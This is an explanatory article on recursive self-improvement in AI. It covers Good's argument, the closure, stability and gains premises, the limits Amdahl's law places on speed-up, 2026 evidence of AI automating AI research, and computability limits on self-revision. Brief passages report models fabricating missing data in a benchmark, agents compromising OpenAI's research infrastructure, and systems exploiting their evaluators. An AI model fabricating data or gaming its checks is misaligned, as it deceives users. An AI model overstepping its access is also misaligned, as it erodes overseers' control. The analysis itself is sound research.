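# Recursive self-improvement: the separate premises of the argument

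## What the argument for recursive self-improvement says

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI helps build a better AI, which in turn helps build the next. The name covers both fast and slow versions, including those in which people still do most of the work. Interest in it comes mainly from the argument that if machines become good enough at designing machines, progress in AI will stop depending on how clever people are, and machine ability could far exceed human ability. The repeated step in this argument contains three claims that can be true or false separately, and much of the dispute comes from people defending one claim against objections to another.

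### Good's argument

The classic statement of the argument is I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. A report Good wrote in 1959 already contained the core of this argument. The 1965 paper also sets out a theory of how assemblies of neurons produce thought, which Good hoped would help people build the first ultraintelligent machine. Good said nothing about later machines except that ultraintelligent machines would design them all. Good thought it more likely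 than not that the first would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

The first inference is fairly strong. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to design something better than itself unless people happened to stop right at the limit of what is possible. An explosion requires this step to repeat. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good leaves the repetition implicit: a first AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on, each better at AI research than the one before. Intelligence can produce a design, but building a working successor also takes chips, electricity and data.

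Recursive self-improvement is a process, and an intelligence explosion is one possible outcome of it, in which AI ability rises rapidly and at an increasing rate. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that would drive such an explosion. The term "recursive self-improvement" is newer than Good's paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) tentatively traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, in 2001. Its scope is disputed, but Ord uses it broadly, including for cases where AI only multiplies the speed of progress by some factor and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. On this usage, evidence that AI speeds up AI research is enough to show that recursive self-improvement is under way, but not whether it will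 end in an explosion.

### The argument as a chain

The argument has a starting point, a step and a conclusion:

1. There is a system, S₀, that does AI research well enough to produce a better successor.
2. Whenever a system Sₙ does AI research well enough for that, it produces a system Sₙ₊₁ that is better, and better at AI research in particular.
3. So the sequence S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on continues, and its later members far surpass the first.

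The argument resembles mathematical induction, which proves a claim for every case by proving it for the first case and showing that each case leads to the next. It differs in two ways. First, induction requires the step to hold for every n, but experiments can check it only for the few systems that exist. Second, the conclusion includes a quantity ("far surpass") that is absent from the step. If each system is better than the last, the sequence rises, but that doesn't establish how high.

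Two ways of writing the step bring out different parts of it. Ord uses an equation for amounts:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

Here $A_n$ is the system's ability after n rounds, and $f(A_n)$ is the improvement that a system of that ability brings about in the next round. Everything about speed and limits depends on the shape of $f$. The equation leaves out who or what does the work. For that, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, have a formula for the parts:

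$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\left(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\right)$$

In the formula, $X^{(k)}$ is the thing being revised at version k, $\Phi^{(k)}$ is the feedback about how well it works, and $\mathcal{I}^{(k)}$ is the improver, which produces the changes. The superscript k on the improver means that it, too, can change between versions. If it stays the same, the formula describes ordinary repeated optimization; recursion in the stronger sense requires the improver to get better. Liu and colleagues warn that a system can improve at its tasks without improving at making improvements.

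Their improver also judges the changes it proposes. Treating the evaluator as a separate part is clearer. The evaluator is whatever determines whether a change counts as an improvement, such as a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. An AI system might write every change while people still decide which ones to keep.

The "system" in the chain can be a whole research and development operation as well as a single program editing its own code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models such an operation, in which case Sₙ might be a company's models together with its staff, computers and tests.

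A *transition* is the step from a system to its successor. Liu and colleagues distinguish refining an output from making a lasting change to the system. A model that criticizes and rewrites its own draft produces a better draft but starts the next task no better than before, so it has not undergone a transition. A *level* is what one can reach by revising a system while its resources (compute, data, tools, sources of answers) stay fixed. Some transitions stay within a level, as when an agent rewrites its own instructions and search routine but keeps running the same model on the same chips. Others add resources, such as a larger computing cluster or new experimental results, and so move to another level.

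### Three claims inside one step

For the chain to run on by itself, three things must hold at each transition.

The *closure premise* is the claim that AI can carry out every necessary step of its own improvement without outside help. This premise can fail while the others hold. For example, AI might design every successor, with nothing lost along the way and large gains still ahead, but each training run might have to wait for people to build and power a new data center. Improvement would then continue only as fast as people could build the data centers, so closure matters more to people who expect an intelligence explosion than to people who only expect AI to help with AI research.

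The *stability premise* is the claim that a successor keeps the abilities and goals on which further improvement depends. This premise alone would fail if AI could run the whole process unaided and large gains remained available, but the training that made a successor better at most tasks also destroyed its skill at AI research. A successor could lose unrelated abilities, such as writing sonnets, without hindering further improvement. Goals matter because a capable successor with different goals might not continue improving AI, or might do so toward ends its predecessor did not have.

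The *gains premise* is the claim that improvements continue from one level to the next and do not shrink so fast that the process stalls. This is the only premise that fails if AI runs the whole process and every successor keeps everything its predecessor had, but each round brings half as much improvement as the last.

Doubts of this kind are older than Good's paper. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann, thinking about automata that build other automata, noticed that artificial machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living organisms evolve into more complex forms. As Zhang and colleagues recount, he explained this by proposing a critical size. Below that size complication is "degenerative", so each machine makes a less complex one, while above it a machine can make others at least as complex as itself. Von Neumann never defined "complication"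 precisely, so we can't use his idea to calculate whether a given AI system is above the critical size. But it does show that a machine's ability to build other machines doesn't determine whether each new machine will be more or less complex than the last.

The division into closure, stability and gains is an analytical tool, and other authors divide the argument differently. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "R&D automatability", where AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost, from "self-sustaining acceleration", where AI can accelerate its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor or training compute. Automatability is close to closure, but it covers research and not, for example, the supply of chips. Self-sustaining acceleration is a stronger condition than the gains premise, because gains can continue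 without speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues use the distinction against Good, arguing that automating research may not lead to the explosion if new ideas become harder to find or some input becomes a bottleneck.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* uses "operational closure" to mean the fraction of a potential gain that survives the whole development pipeline, which is different from the closure premise. A process with many people in it can have high operational closure if they check and adopt AI-generated contributions efficiently, and a highly autonomous process can have low operational closure if its outputs keep failing evaluation. The paper also uses the term "frontier hardness" for the decline in the productivity of further improvement as capability advances, which belongs with the gains premise.

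In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) also distinguishes between autonomy over improvement, practical effectiveness and "strict ascent", which means becoming able to decide questions that no program could decide with the old resources. Lu separates them because each needs its own evidence, and the same reason applies to closure, stability and gains. An agent that chooses and makes lasting changes to its own improver has shown autonomy, but finding out whether the new improver is better requires comparing it with the old one from the same starting point and on the same budget.

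### When every successor is better and growth still stops

Suppose closure and stability hold perfectly. A system with ability 100, on some agreed scale, builds a successor that is 10% better. That successor builds one that is 5% better than itself, the next gain is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Ability rises to 110, then 115.5, then about 118.4, 119.9 and 120.6. It keeps rising but never exceeds about 121.4, so the total improvement over infinitely many generations is about 21%.

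The ceiling follows from the sum of the gains, which is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 + … = 0.20. For any positive gain x, 1 + x is less than $e^x$, so the product of all the factors is less than $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.22. Ability therefore cannot grow by more than 22%, however long the process runs. The conclusion that later systems far surpass the first is false in this example, even though every system n builds a better system n + 1.

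However, ability can also grow without limit when the gains shrink. Suppose the gain in each round is 10% divided by the round number, giving 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. These gains approach zero, but their sum grows without limit, and so does ability. For amounts added to ability, Ord gives the matching condition that ability eventually passes every finite bound if and only if the additions sum to infinity. Growth without a ceiling may still be too slow to matter much in practice. In the example above, ability takes more than 600 rounds to double, compared with eight rounds at a steady 10%.

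The halving sequence and the slower-shrinking one both begin with gains of 10% and 5%, so an observer who had watched two generations could not tell whether the process had a ceiling at 21% or no ceiling. The percentages also only make sense on a scale where a 10% gain in ability has a definite meaning, and Ord notes that researchers do not agree on what such a scale should measure.

### What a loop would have to cover

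Closure is a claim about "every necessary step", so it depends on what the steps are. For a large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots and AI agents, developers first collect data, mostly text and code, and filter out what is useless or harmful. In pretraining, a neural network with billions or more of adjustable numbers, called parameters, learns to predict the next piece of text. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of specialized chips. The resulting model contains a lot of information but is awkward to use. Post-training turns it into an assistant or agent. Liu and colleagues survey the main methods, which are training on examples of good answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards results such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. In evaluation, developers test what the model can do and whether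 it is safe to release. In deployment, they run it on servers for users and connect it to a harness, the surrounding software that supplies memory, tools and workflows. Failures in use then inform the next round of development. People also have to decide which research ideas are worth trying, run the experiments, and obtain the chips and electricity for all of this work.

AI can contribute to this work at many points. Ord lists better processes for making chips, better chip designs, cheaper pretraining, pretraining that yields a more capable model, a model fine-tuning its own parameters, and a model changing its own harness. Some of these loops need much more from outside the model than others, since a new way of making chips requires a factory, while a model with the right permissions can rewrite its harness in an afternoon.

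By late 2026 AI was doing a large part of the work done on computers. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how coding changed at the company. Until 2023 people wrote the code themselves. Then they copied short snippets from chatbots, and later agents edited whole files. By 2026 agents ran code on their own and delegated hours of work to other agents. The company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. The essay says "We are not there yet" about an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. In November, Linford (2026) reported in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code.

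Code is only part of research, and Kwa (2026) of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, stresses that eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. Kwa still estimates that coding agents had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, assuming the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, but others at METR disagree. METR later studied the company from the inside. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at about that point, when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.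 The company wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read METR's report as evidence that it already had.

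## Whether AI can carry out every step of its own improvement

The closure premise holds that AI can carry out every step of its own improvement, so it is false as long as people must still do even one essential task. Overall speed-up figures cannot show whether the premise is true, because AI can double the speed of a company's research while people still do such a task. The evidence also differs greatly between steps of the research loop.

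### The research loop in 2026

AI contributes least to choosing which problems to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of its researchers' coding agents into six kinds of work, from deciding what to work on to communicating findings. Output of every kind grew between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. This measure may understate AI's role in planning, since a decision to drop a project takes one sentence while the code for a project takes thousands of lines. But OpenAI states that people still set its research priorities, and Anthropic lists choosing which problems matter among the things people do better "for now".

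*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research papers, divides choosing research directions into two parts. The first is judging a proposed direction, which researchers can test. SoundnessBench tests models on 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from machine learning conference submissions that reviewers had already scored for soundness. All twelve leading models tested tended to be too optimistic about the proposals. The second part is coming up with directions and noticing when a question is no longer worth answering, which no benchmark yet covers.

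Once people have chosen a problem, AI agents can propose changes, sometimes better than researchers do. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as it does after training on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

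Anthropic also tested models on smaller decisions. It chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. A judge model that was shown how the session ended preferred the suggestion of Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when the researcher could have done better, so this result doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than the researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

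Writing code is the most automated step. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders were already giving a figure of 90% or more, but that included scripts and experimental code. Neither figure shows who decided what to build, how long people spent giving instructions and checking the result, or whether the code was worth writing. Anthropic itself calls its eightfold rise in code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

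Staff surveys are not much more reliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. The problems included the sample size, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty people have in estimating how much AI helps them.

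Agents now do much of the work of running experiments. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work, whereas before June it had used less agent time than human time. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the company has not shown that this yields 3.1 times as much science. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power than in 2025. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI nevertheless judged that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

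Agents do especially well when the aim of an experiment is to improve a single number. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs won't become 52 times faster, but it is fair to compare the models with each other and with the researcher.

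AI has also taken over some of the judging. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic ran it on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Research findings are harder to judge than code. In ResearchArena, a test described by Chen and colleagues, agents carried out whole research projects. Automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts rated the best agent's papers as highly as the average human conference submission. Reviewers who also examined the underlying code and results judged those ratings too generous. In another test, SciIntegrity-Bench, the only right answer was to admit that the task could not be done. When data were missing, all seven models tested made some up, and they differed only in whether they disclosed it.

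AI can handle parts of the last step, training the successor, at small scale. Clark, a co-author of Anthropic's essay, cites PostTrainBench in the May 2026 newsletter essay *Automating AI Research*. In this test, agents fine-tune small open models to do better on set benchmarks. The best agents scored 25–28%, against 51% for the versions trained by the models' own developers. Chen and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, A-Evolve-Training, which ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model. People set the objective and the range of options to search. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human in the loop, the system then proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs and decided what to keep. It came eighth of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the top human entry. Pretraining a new frontier model is a far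 larger job, and Clark expects a model to train its successor from end to end at a smaller scale first.

Companies have kept the decision to release a successor in human hands. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. A company could already let an AI system make such decisions, so whether AI carries out this step depends more on permission than on ability.

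As of late 2026, AI could not carry out every step of its own improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models puts them "well below the capability of our human researchers and engineers". METR (2026), which tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its November release, found a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. In May, Clark forecast at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement.

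### How much the remaining human work slows the whole

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes the work that used to fill 90 of them ten times faster. Those 90 days shrink to 9, but the other 10 stay as they were. The project now takes 19 days, so it goes about 5.3 times faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the work by a factor s, then

$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

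Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, the term p/s approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 10 when p is 0.9. Even infinitely fast AI could not make this project more than ten times faster. The 10 days of unautomated work have gone from a tenth of the project to more than half of it. Similarly, OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

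Making AI a hundred times faster at the same 90% of the work raises the overall speed-up from 5.3 to about 9.2. Extending AI to 99% of the work, still at ten times the speed, has the same effect, but only this second change raises the ceiling, from 10 to 100. The ceiling disappears only when p reaches 1, which is what the closure premise requires. Short of that, people still limit the pace, although research at 100 times its former speed would be an enormous change.

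The p in the formula is a share of working time, so it can't be inferred from the share of code written by AI. If writing code took half of a researcher's time and AI now did all of it instantly, the researcher would work only twice as fast. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, similarly said in Patel's podcast discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive". At Anthropic, for example, human review of code has become a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue.

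The usual reply is that the formula describes one fixed way of working, and people can change how they work. They can automate more of the work, perhaps including the parts that need research taste. Anthropic suggests that AI systems may fail at research taste for a time and then get good at it, as they did with explaining jokes. People can also reorganize the work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team dropped the sessions and spent the time on other improvements.

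Researchers can also substitute plentiful work for scarce work. A researcher who can't tell which of twenty experiments is most promising can run all twenty. Kwa offers a way to check whether this is happening. Suppose other work had taken half of researchers' time, and each piece of research needed a fixed amount of both that work and code. Faster coding could then at most double the amount of code. At Anthropic it rose eightfold. So either much of the extra code is wordy or of little use, or the staff have found ways to get more out of code, for example by testing more ideas. The eightfold rise doesn't show which explanation is right, but it is evidence against the strict version of the bottleneck argument.

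Running every experiment can substitute for choosing the best one only within limits. Twenty experiments take about twenty times the compute of one, and compute may limit the returns to research. Running them all also helps only if there is a way to tell which one worked.

### Why judging is the hardest step

A model can produce unlimited text, code and training examples, but quantity alone does not make its successor better. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, illustrate this with the simplest possible loop, in which the successor learns to imitate its predecessor's output. Let Q be the probability distribution of the predecessor's outputs and R that of the successor. Standard training chooses R to make the average of −log R(x) as small as possible over outputs x drawn from Q. This average splits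 into two terms:

$$-\sum_x Q(x)\log R(x) \;=\; -\sum_x Q(x)\log Q(x) \;+\; \sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{R(x)}$$

The first term, the entropy of Q, does not depend on the successor. The second measures how far R is from Q and is zero only when they are the same. Perfect training therefore reproduces the predecessor. If training is imperfect, the successor will differ from the predecessor, but nothing in the procedure makes it better.

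Filtering a model's answers with a test can improve the training data for its successor if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. Suppose that 30% of the model's answers are right, and that the successor trains only on answers that pass. If 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones pass, the share of right answers in the training data rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%. If right and wrong answers pass equally often, the share stays at 30%. If 60% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones pass, the share falls to about 22%.

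Something like the last case can happen when a model judges itself. Chen and colleagues cite work by Tan and others showing that rewards tied to a model's own confidence favor the mistakes it is most confident about. So the standard of success has to be independent, meaning that the judge does not share the model's errors.

Computers can check the results of games and formal proofs. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a program can play against itself millions of times and learn from the results. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that is, to write it in a form that a computer can check. An agent can make thousands of failed attempts at a task like this without anyone having to read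 them. People only have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

Scientists check their ideas by observation and experiment, as Zenil and colleagues note, and engineers check theirs by measuring performance. AI research does some of each. Researchers can easily check whether a program runs, how fast it is and how it scores on a benchmark, but it is much harder to check whether the explanation for a result is right, whether the result will hold for a larger model, or whether it matters.

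Chen and colleagues rank the available signals by reliability. Proof checkers come first, then tests and benchmarks, which are reliable but incomplete, then models trained or prompted to act as judges, and last a model's confidence in its own answers. The strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use signals near the top. The survey presents this as an observed pattern, not a measured law, and it may partly reflect researchers' preference for fields where checking is easy. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) found that 69% of 45 self-improving systems worked toward a target a machine could check, such as a test suite or an answer key.

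Chen and colleagues describe the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three companies spent ten rounds criticizing and revising their own answers with no outside feedback. The amount of informational change per round fell by 55%, and the models mostly reworded what they had. A single verification step in the third round was enough to make them revise substantively again.

### When the evaluator has to improve too

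An evaluator does not always have to be as capable as the system it evaluates. For example, a proof checker can stay the same while the system that writes the proofs keeps improving, because a step doesn't become harder to check when the idea behind it is cleverer.

Most evaluators eventually stop being reliable, though. Once models reach the top score on a benchmark, it no longer distinguishes better models from worse ones. A test suite misses bugs that its writers didn't anticipate. When the evaluator is itself a trained model, optimizing against it at first raises the true quality of the output and then lowers it, because the system learns to exploit the evaluator's mistakes. A long series of improvements therefore requires new evaluators and a way to determine whether each one is better than the last.

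The old evaluator is a poor choice for deciding whether a new one is better. If the new evaluator catches errors that the old one missed, the two will disagree on those cases, and the new one will look worse by the old one's standard. The decision needs further evidence about which evaluator was right in those cases.

Chen and colleagues found at least five projects in 2026 that improve the evaluator alongside the system. In one of them, a model writes new tests along with the code that the tests judge. They consider it an open question whether such designs avoid the problem of shared errors or only move it. The best evidence that a system can avoid the problem comes from A-Evolve-Training. Partway through its run, the system's internal score kept reaching new highs while its score on the outside measure stayed the same. The system detected this and from then on treated a high internal score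 as a reason to distrust a candidate.

This is impressive, but the system had an outside score to compare with, and it used one evaluator to correct another. It also did not have to assess whether the competition was worth entering. A loop with honest, reliable evaluators can still run for years on a question that no longer matters. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in" and note that it is hard to detect from inside the loop because all the loop's own measures may look good.

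### Wu and Patel on whether AI research can be checked

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI research resembles mathematics in having many measures of success that a machine can check. If that is right, judging is much less of an obstacle than it seems. In a post on X, Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a measure before a system can improve on it. Wu wrote that turning vague aims into measures that a system can't exploit is "most of the game of making AGI", and that it requires data and test environments that define what is good. Wu thought that Patel had skipped the hard part by saying that AI would automate the data.

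Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered in two parts. First, Patel listed several measures. One, for pretraining, is the loss on held-out text, which is how badly a model predicts text that developers kept out of its training. Others would work for any kind of AI: how quickly it masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and how fast it could figure out general relativity if it had seen only data from before 1700. Second, advances in learning methods tend to be general, so a real advance should show up on many measures. For example, researchers invented the transformer, the design behind current language models, to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating text and images too.

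Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of the improvement in the data came from better filtering and better ways of generating synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do this work without being experts in the texts' subjects, so an AI system that could do machine learning research could presumably do it too.

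Patel's argument is more convincing on pretraining. Developers already rely on held-out loss, which is precise and hard for a model to game as long as the text really is held out. Wu's objection is stronger for post-training, because Patel's study covers public pretraining data, not the environments in which agents learn to do useful work.

Patel's other measures also have gaps. Patel says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, some of the hardest in mathematics, but can't replace Patel's video editor. A score based on open problems can apparently rise a long way without the general ability Patel wants it to track. In the earlier podcast discussion, Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra described a future like this, in which AI systems are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark but persistently worse at real-world tasks. Millidge thought it unlikely because reinforcement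 learning already produces skills that carry over to new tasks.

The claim that real advances are general gives Patel a partial answer to the worry about gaming. A trick that exploits one measure should raise that measure without raising the others, as happened with A-Evolve-Training's internal score. This works as long as some measures stay independent of the system and a human or AI keeps comparing them. Wu and Patel disagree mainly about how much of that work is left, and the amount probably differs between predicting text and editing video.

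### A loop without people and a loop without outside information

"Closing the loop" can mean removing people or removing outside information, and either can happen without the other. Zenil and colleagues describe an autonomous scientific agent that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its ideas to independent checkers. Such an agent might need almost no human help, but experimental results or the checkers could still show that its ideas are wrong. Conversely, a person who clicks "continue" after each round of a model's self-criticism is in the loop but adds no information to it.

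The closure premise concerns only whether AI or people carry out the steps. An AI system that designs an experiment, runs it and reads the result has done those steps itself, even though the result comes from outside the system. Arguments that a system can't improve by training on its own unfiltered output therefore don't count against this premise. Fixed-resource closure, a mathematical limit on what a program can decide without a new source of answers, does not depend on whether people are involved.

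In practice the two overlap, because people supply some of the information. A system can measure the speed of its code on its own, but to find out whether users like its answers, it must ask them or use a model of their preferences that somebody has checked.

### How closed the loops in published research are

The survey by Chen and colleagues gives the broadest picture of what researchers have built. Its authors collected 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, 871 from searches on seven topics and 379 from later searches in areas that the first had covered poorly. About three-quarters of the papers date from 2026. The authors sorted the technical work by what improves, and put theory and safety in a separate group:

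| What improves | Papers |
|---|---|
| The system while in use (its answers, memory, tools or harness) | 393 |
| The model, through training on data or rewards it generates | 340 |
| The evaluator | 318 |
| The research process itself | 139 |
| Theory, limits and safety | 60 |

They also distinguished three degrees of closure, according to who or what confirms that a change is an improvement. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person reviews each change. In a human-on-the-loop system, a test or a judge model automatically checks whether each change is an improvement, while people audit the results and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, confirms and applies its own changes without human review.

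Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group. Closed loops are rare in every category, and rarest in work on automating research. The authors consider closed loops most important when the system also rewrites its own evaluator, because it could then change what counts as an improvement without anyone checking. Of the published systems they found, A-Evolve-Training comes closest to a model developing another model on its own.

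Research has not moved steadily toward AI that carries out every step itself. Early systems often had a model criticize and rewrite its own answers with no outside check. Huang and colleagues then found that language models mostly could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse. Almost all the newer systems in the survey that revise answers use an outside signal, such as the result of running the code or a source they look up. Chen and colleagues describe this as a retreat from autonomy that made the systems more reliable.

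The numbers are approximate. Keyword rules sorted most of the papers, one person made corrections, and about 54 of the 379 papers from the later searches were only loosely related to the subject. The choice of search terms also affected the size of each category. A larger limitation is that AI companies, which have the most capable models and the most compute, publish only part of what they do, so closed loops may be more common there than the survey can show.

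## What self-revision can and cannot reach with fixed resources

Even if an AI system could run its whole improvement process without people, it would start with certain resources, and there are questions that no program can answer using only those resources. Lu identifies exactly which ones. The model covers only yes-or-no questions and leaves out time, so it can't be used to predict how fast AI will improve. But it separates three things that people often conflate in informal arguments: rewriting oneself, settling on right answers, and becoming able to answer questions that were previously out of reach.

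### Turing machines, oracles and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. It follows a finite list of instructions and reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. Given enough time, it can compute anything an ordinary digital computer can. A task here is a set D of whole numbers, and a machine decides the task if, for every whole number, it eventually stops and correctly outputs whether the number is in D. Since a number can encode any finite text, a task might be to tell which chess positions are winning for White.

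No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose a program H could. A programmer could then write a second program that takes any program's code and uses H to check whether that program stops when given its own code as input. If H outputs "yes", the second program runs forever, and if H outputs "no", it stops. When the second program is given its own code, it stops exactly when H outputs that it doesn't, so H is wrong about at least one program.

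Alan Turing also imagined machines with an oracle, a source of answers that *Biological arrow of time* (2024) places "beyond the system boundary". A machine with an oracle for a set A can submit any number and immediately learn whether it is in A. The oracle can stand for a database, a laboratory or a teacher. If some machine with this oracle decides D, then D is *reducible* to A, written $D \leq_T A$. For example, a machine with an oracle for the halting problem can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers, which no ordinary program can do. The machine writes a program that tries every combination of whole numbers and stops at the first solution, then asks the oracle whether that program stops.

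Lu gathers all the tasks that machines can decide with the help of A into one class:

$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \leq_T A\}$$

This defines a level exactly for yes-or-no tasks. Some tasks lie outside the class for any A, because the argument about H also applies to machines with an oracle. No machine with an oracle for A can decide which machines with that oracle stop. Mathematicians call this harder task the jump of A and write it A′.

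### One machine can run the whole process

Lu represents a self-improving agent by a list of everything about it that can change: its solver, harness, memory, data, trainer, evaluator, improver and history. A rule T, which may consult the oracle, turns each version of the list into the next:

$$s_{t+1} = T^A(s_t)$$

The improver is an entry in the list like any other. When it rewrites itself, that entry changes, but the machine that runs it can stay the same, just as a computer doesn't need a new processor to run a new program. One fixed machine with an oracle for A can therefore run the agent's entire history, including changes to the evaluator and the stopping rule. If the process always finishes with the right answer, this machine decides the task, so the task was in $\mathcal{C}(A)$ from the beginning. This holds even if the number of revisions has no preset limit.

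This is Lu's simulation theorem, and fixed-resource closure follows from it. An agent that rewrites its own improver a million times still cannot decide A′ from A. The theorem covers the choice of programs as well as the programs themselves. This matters because either "print yes" or "print no" correctly answers any single yes-or-no question, and the difficulty is choosing between them.

If the agent gains a new source of answers, E, everything it can then decide is in the class for A and E combined. This class is larger than $\mathcal{C}(A)$ exactly when E is outside $\mathcal{C}(A)$, and in that case the agent can decide something new even if its program only forwards questions to E. A finite file never enlarges the class, because a programmer could have copied the file into the program at the start. So in this theory, training on a finite set of data does not take a model out of $\mathcal{C}(A)$,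 although it may make the model much more useful.

People can be one of these sources of answers. Lu imagines a person who privately chooses "yes" or "no", and a system that has to output the choice. If nothing the system can observe depends on the choice, no amount of self-revision will recover it. A single truthful message from the person is enough, and from then on the system needs no help. But Lu's theorems don't show that people could supply the answers that machines lack, since there is no proof that people can solve the halting problem either.

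### Settling on an answer without being able to certify it

A program can eventually settle on the right answer to a question it cannot decide. For example, to guess whether another program stops, it can run that program step by step, output "no" while it runs, and switch to "yes" if it stops. The answer changes at most once, and the one it settles on is always correct.

A "no" never becomes certain, because the other program may still stop at the next step. If some method could calculate, for each program, a time after which the guess was sure to be right, anyone could solve the halting problem by waiting until that time and reading the guess. Lu concludes that no general method can certify that a process of revision has settled, even among processes that change their answer at most once.

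By the limit lemma, a classical theorem, a process that uses A can settle on the right answers to a task through this kind of revision if and only if the task is in $\mathcal{C}(A')$, the class one jump above. Many such processes settle on answers that a program could have decided anyway, so revising until the answer stops changing does not show that a process can go beyond what a program can decide.

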